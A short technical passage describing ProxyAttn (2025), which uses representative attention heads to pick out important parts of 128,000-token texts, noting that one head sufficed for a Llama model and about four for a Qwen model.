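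*ProxyAttn* (2025) uses representative heads only to estimate which parts of a long text are important enough to attend to. In tests on 128,000-token texts, one representative was enough for all 32 heads of a Llama model, while a Qwen model needed about four. Heads can select the same parts and still divide their attention among them very differently, so this is a much weaker similarity than being able to use each other's patterns.
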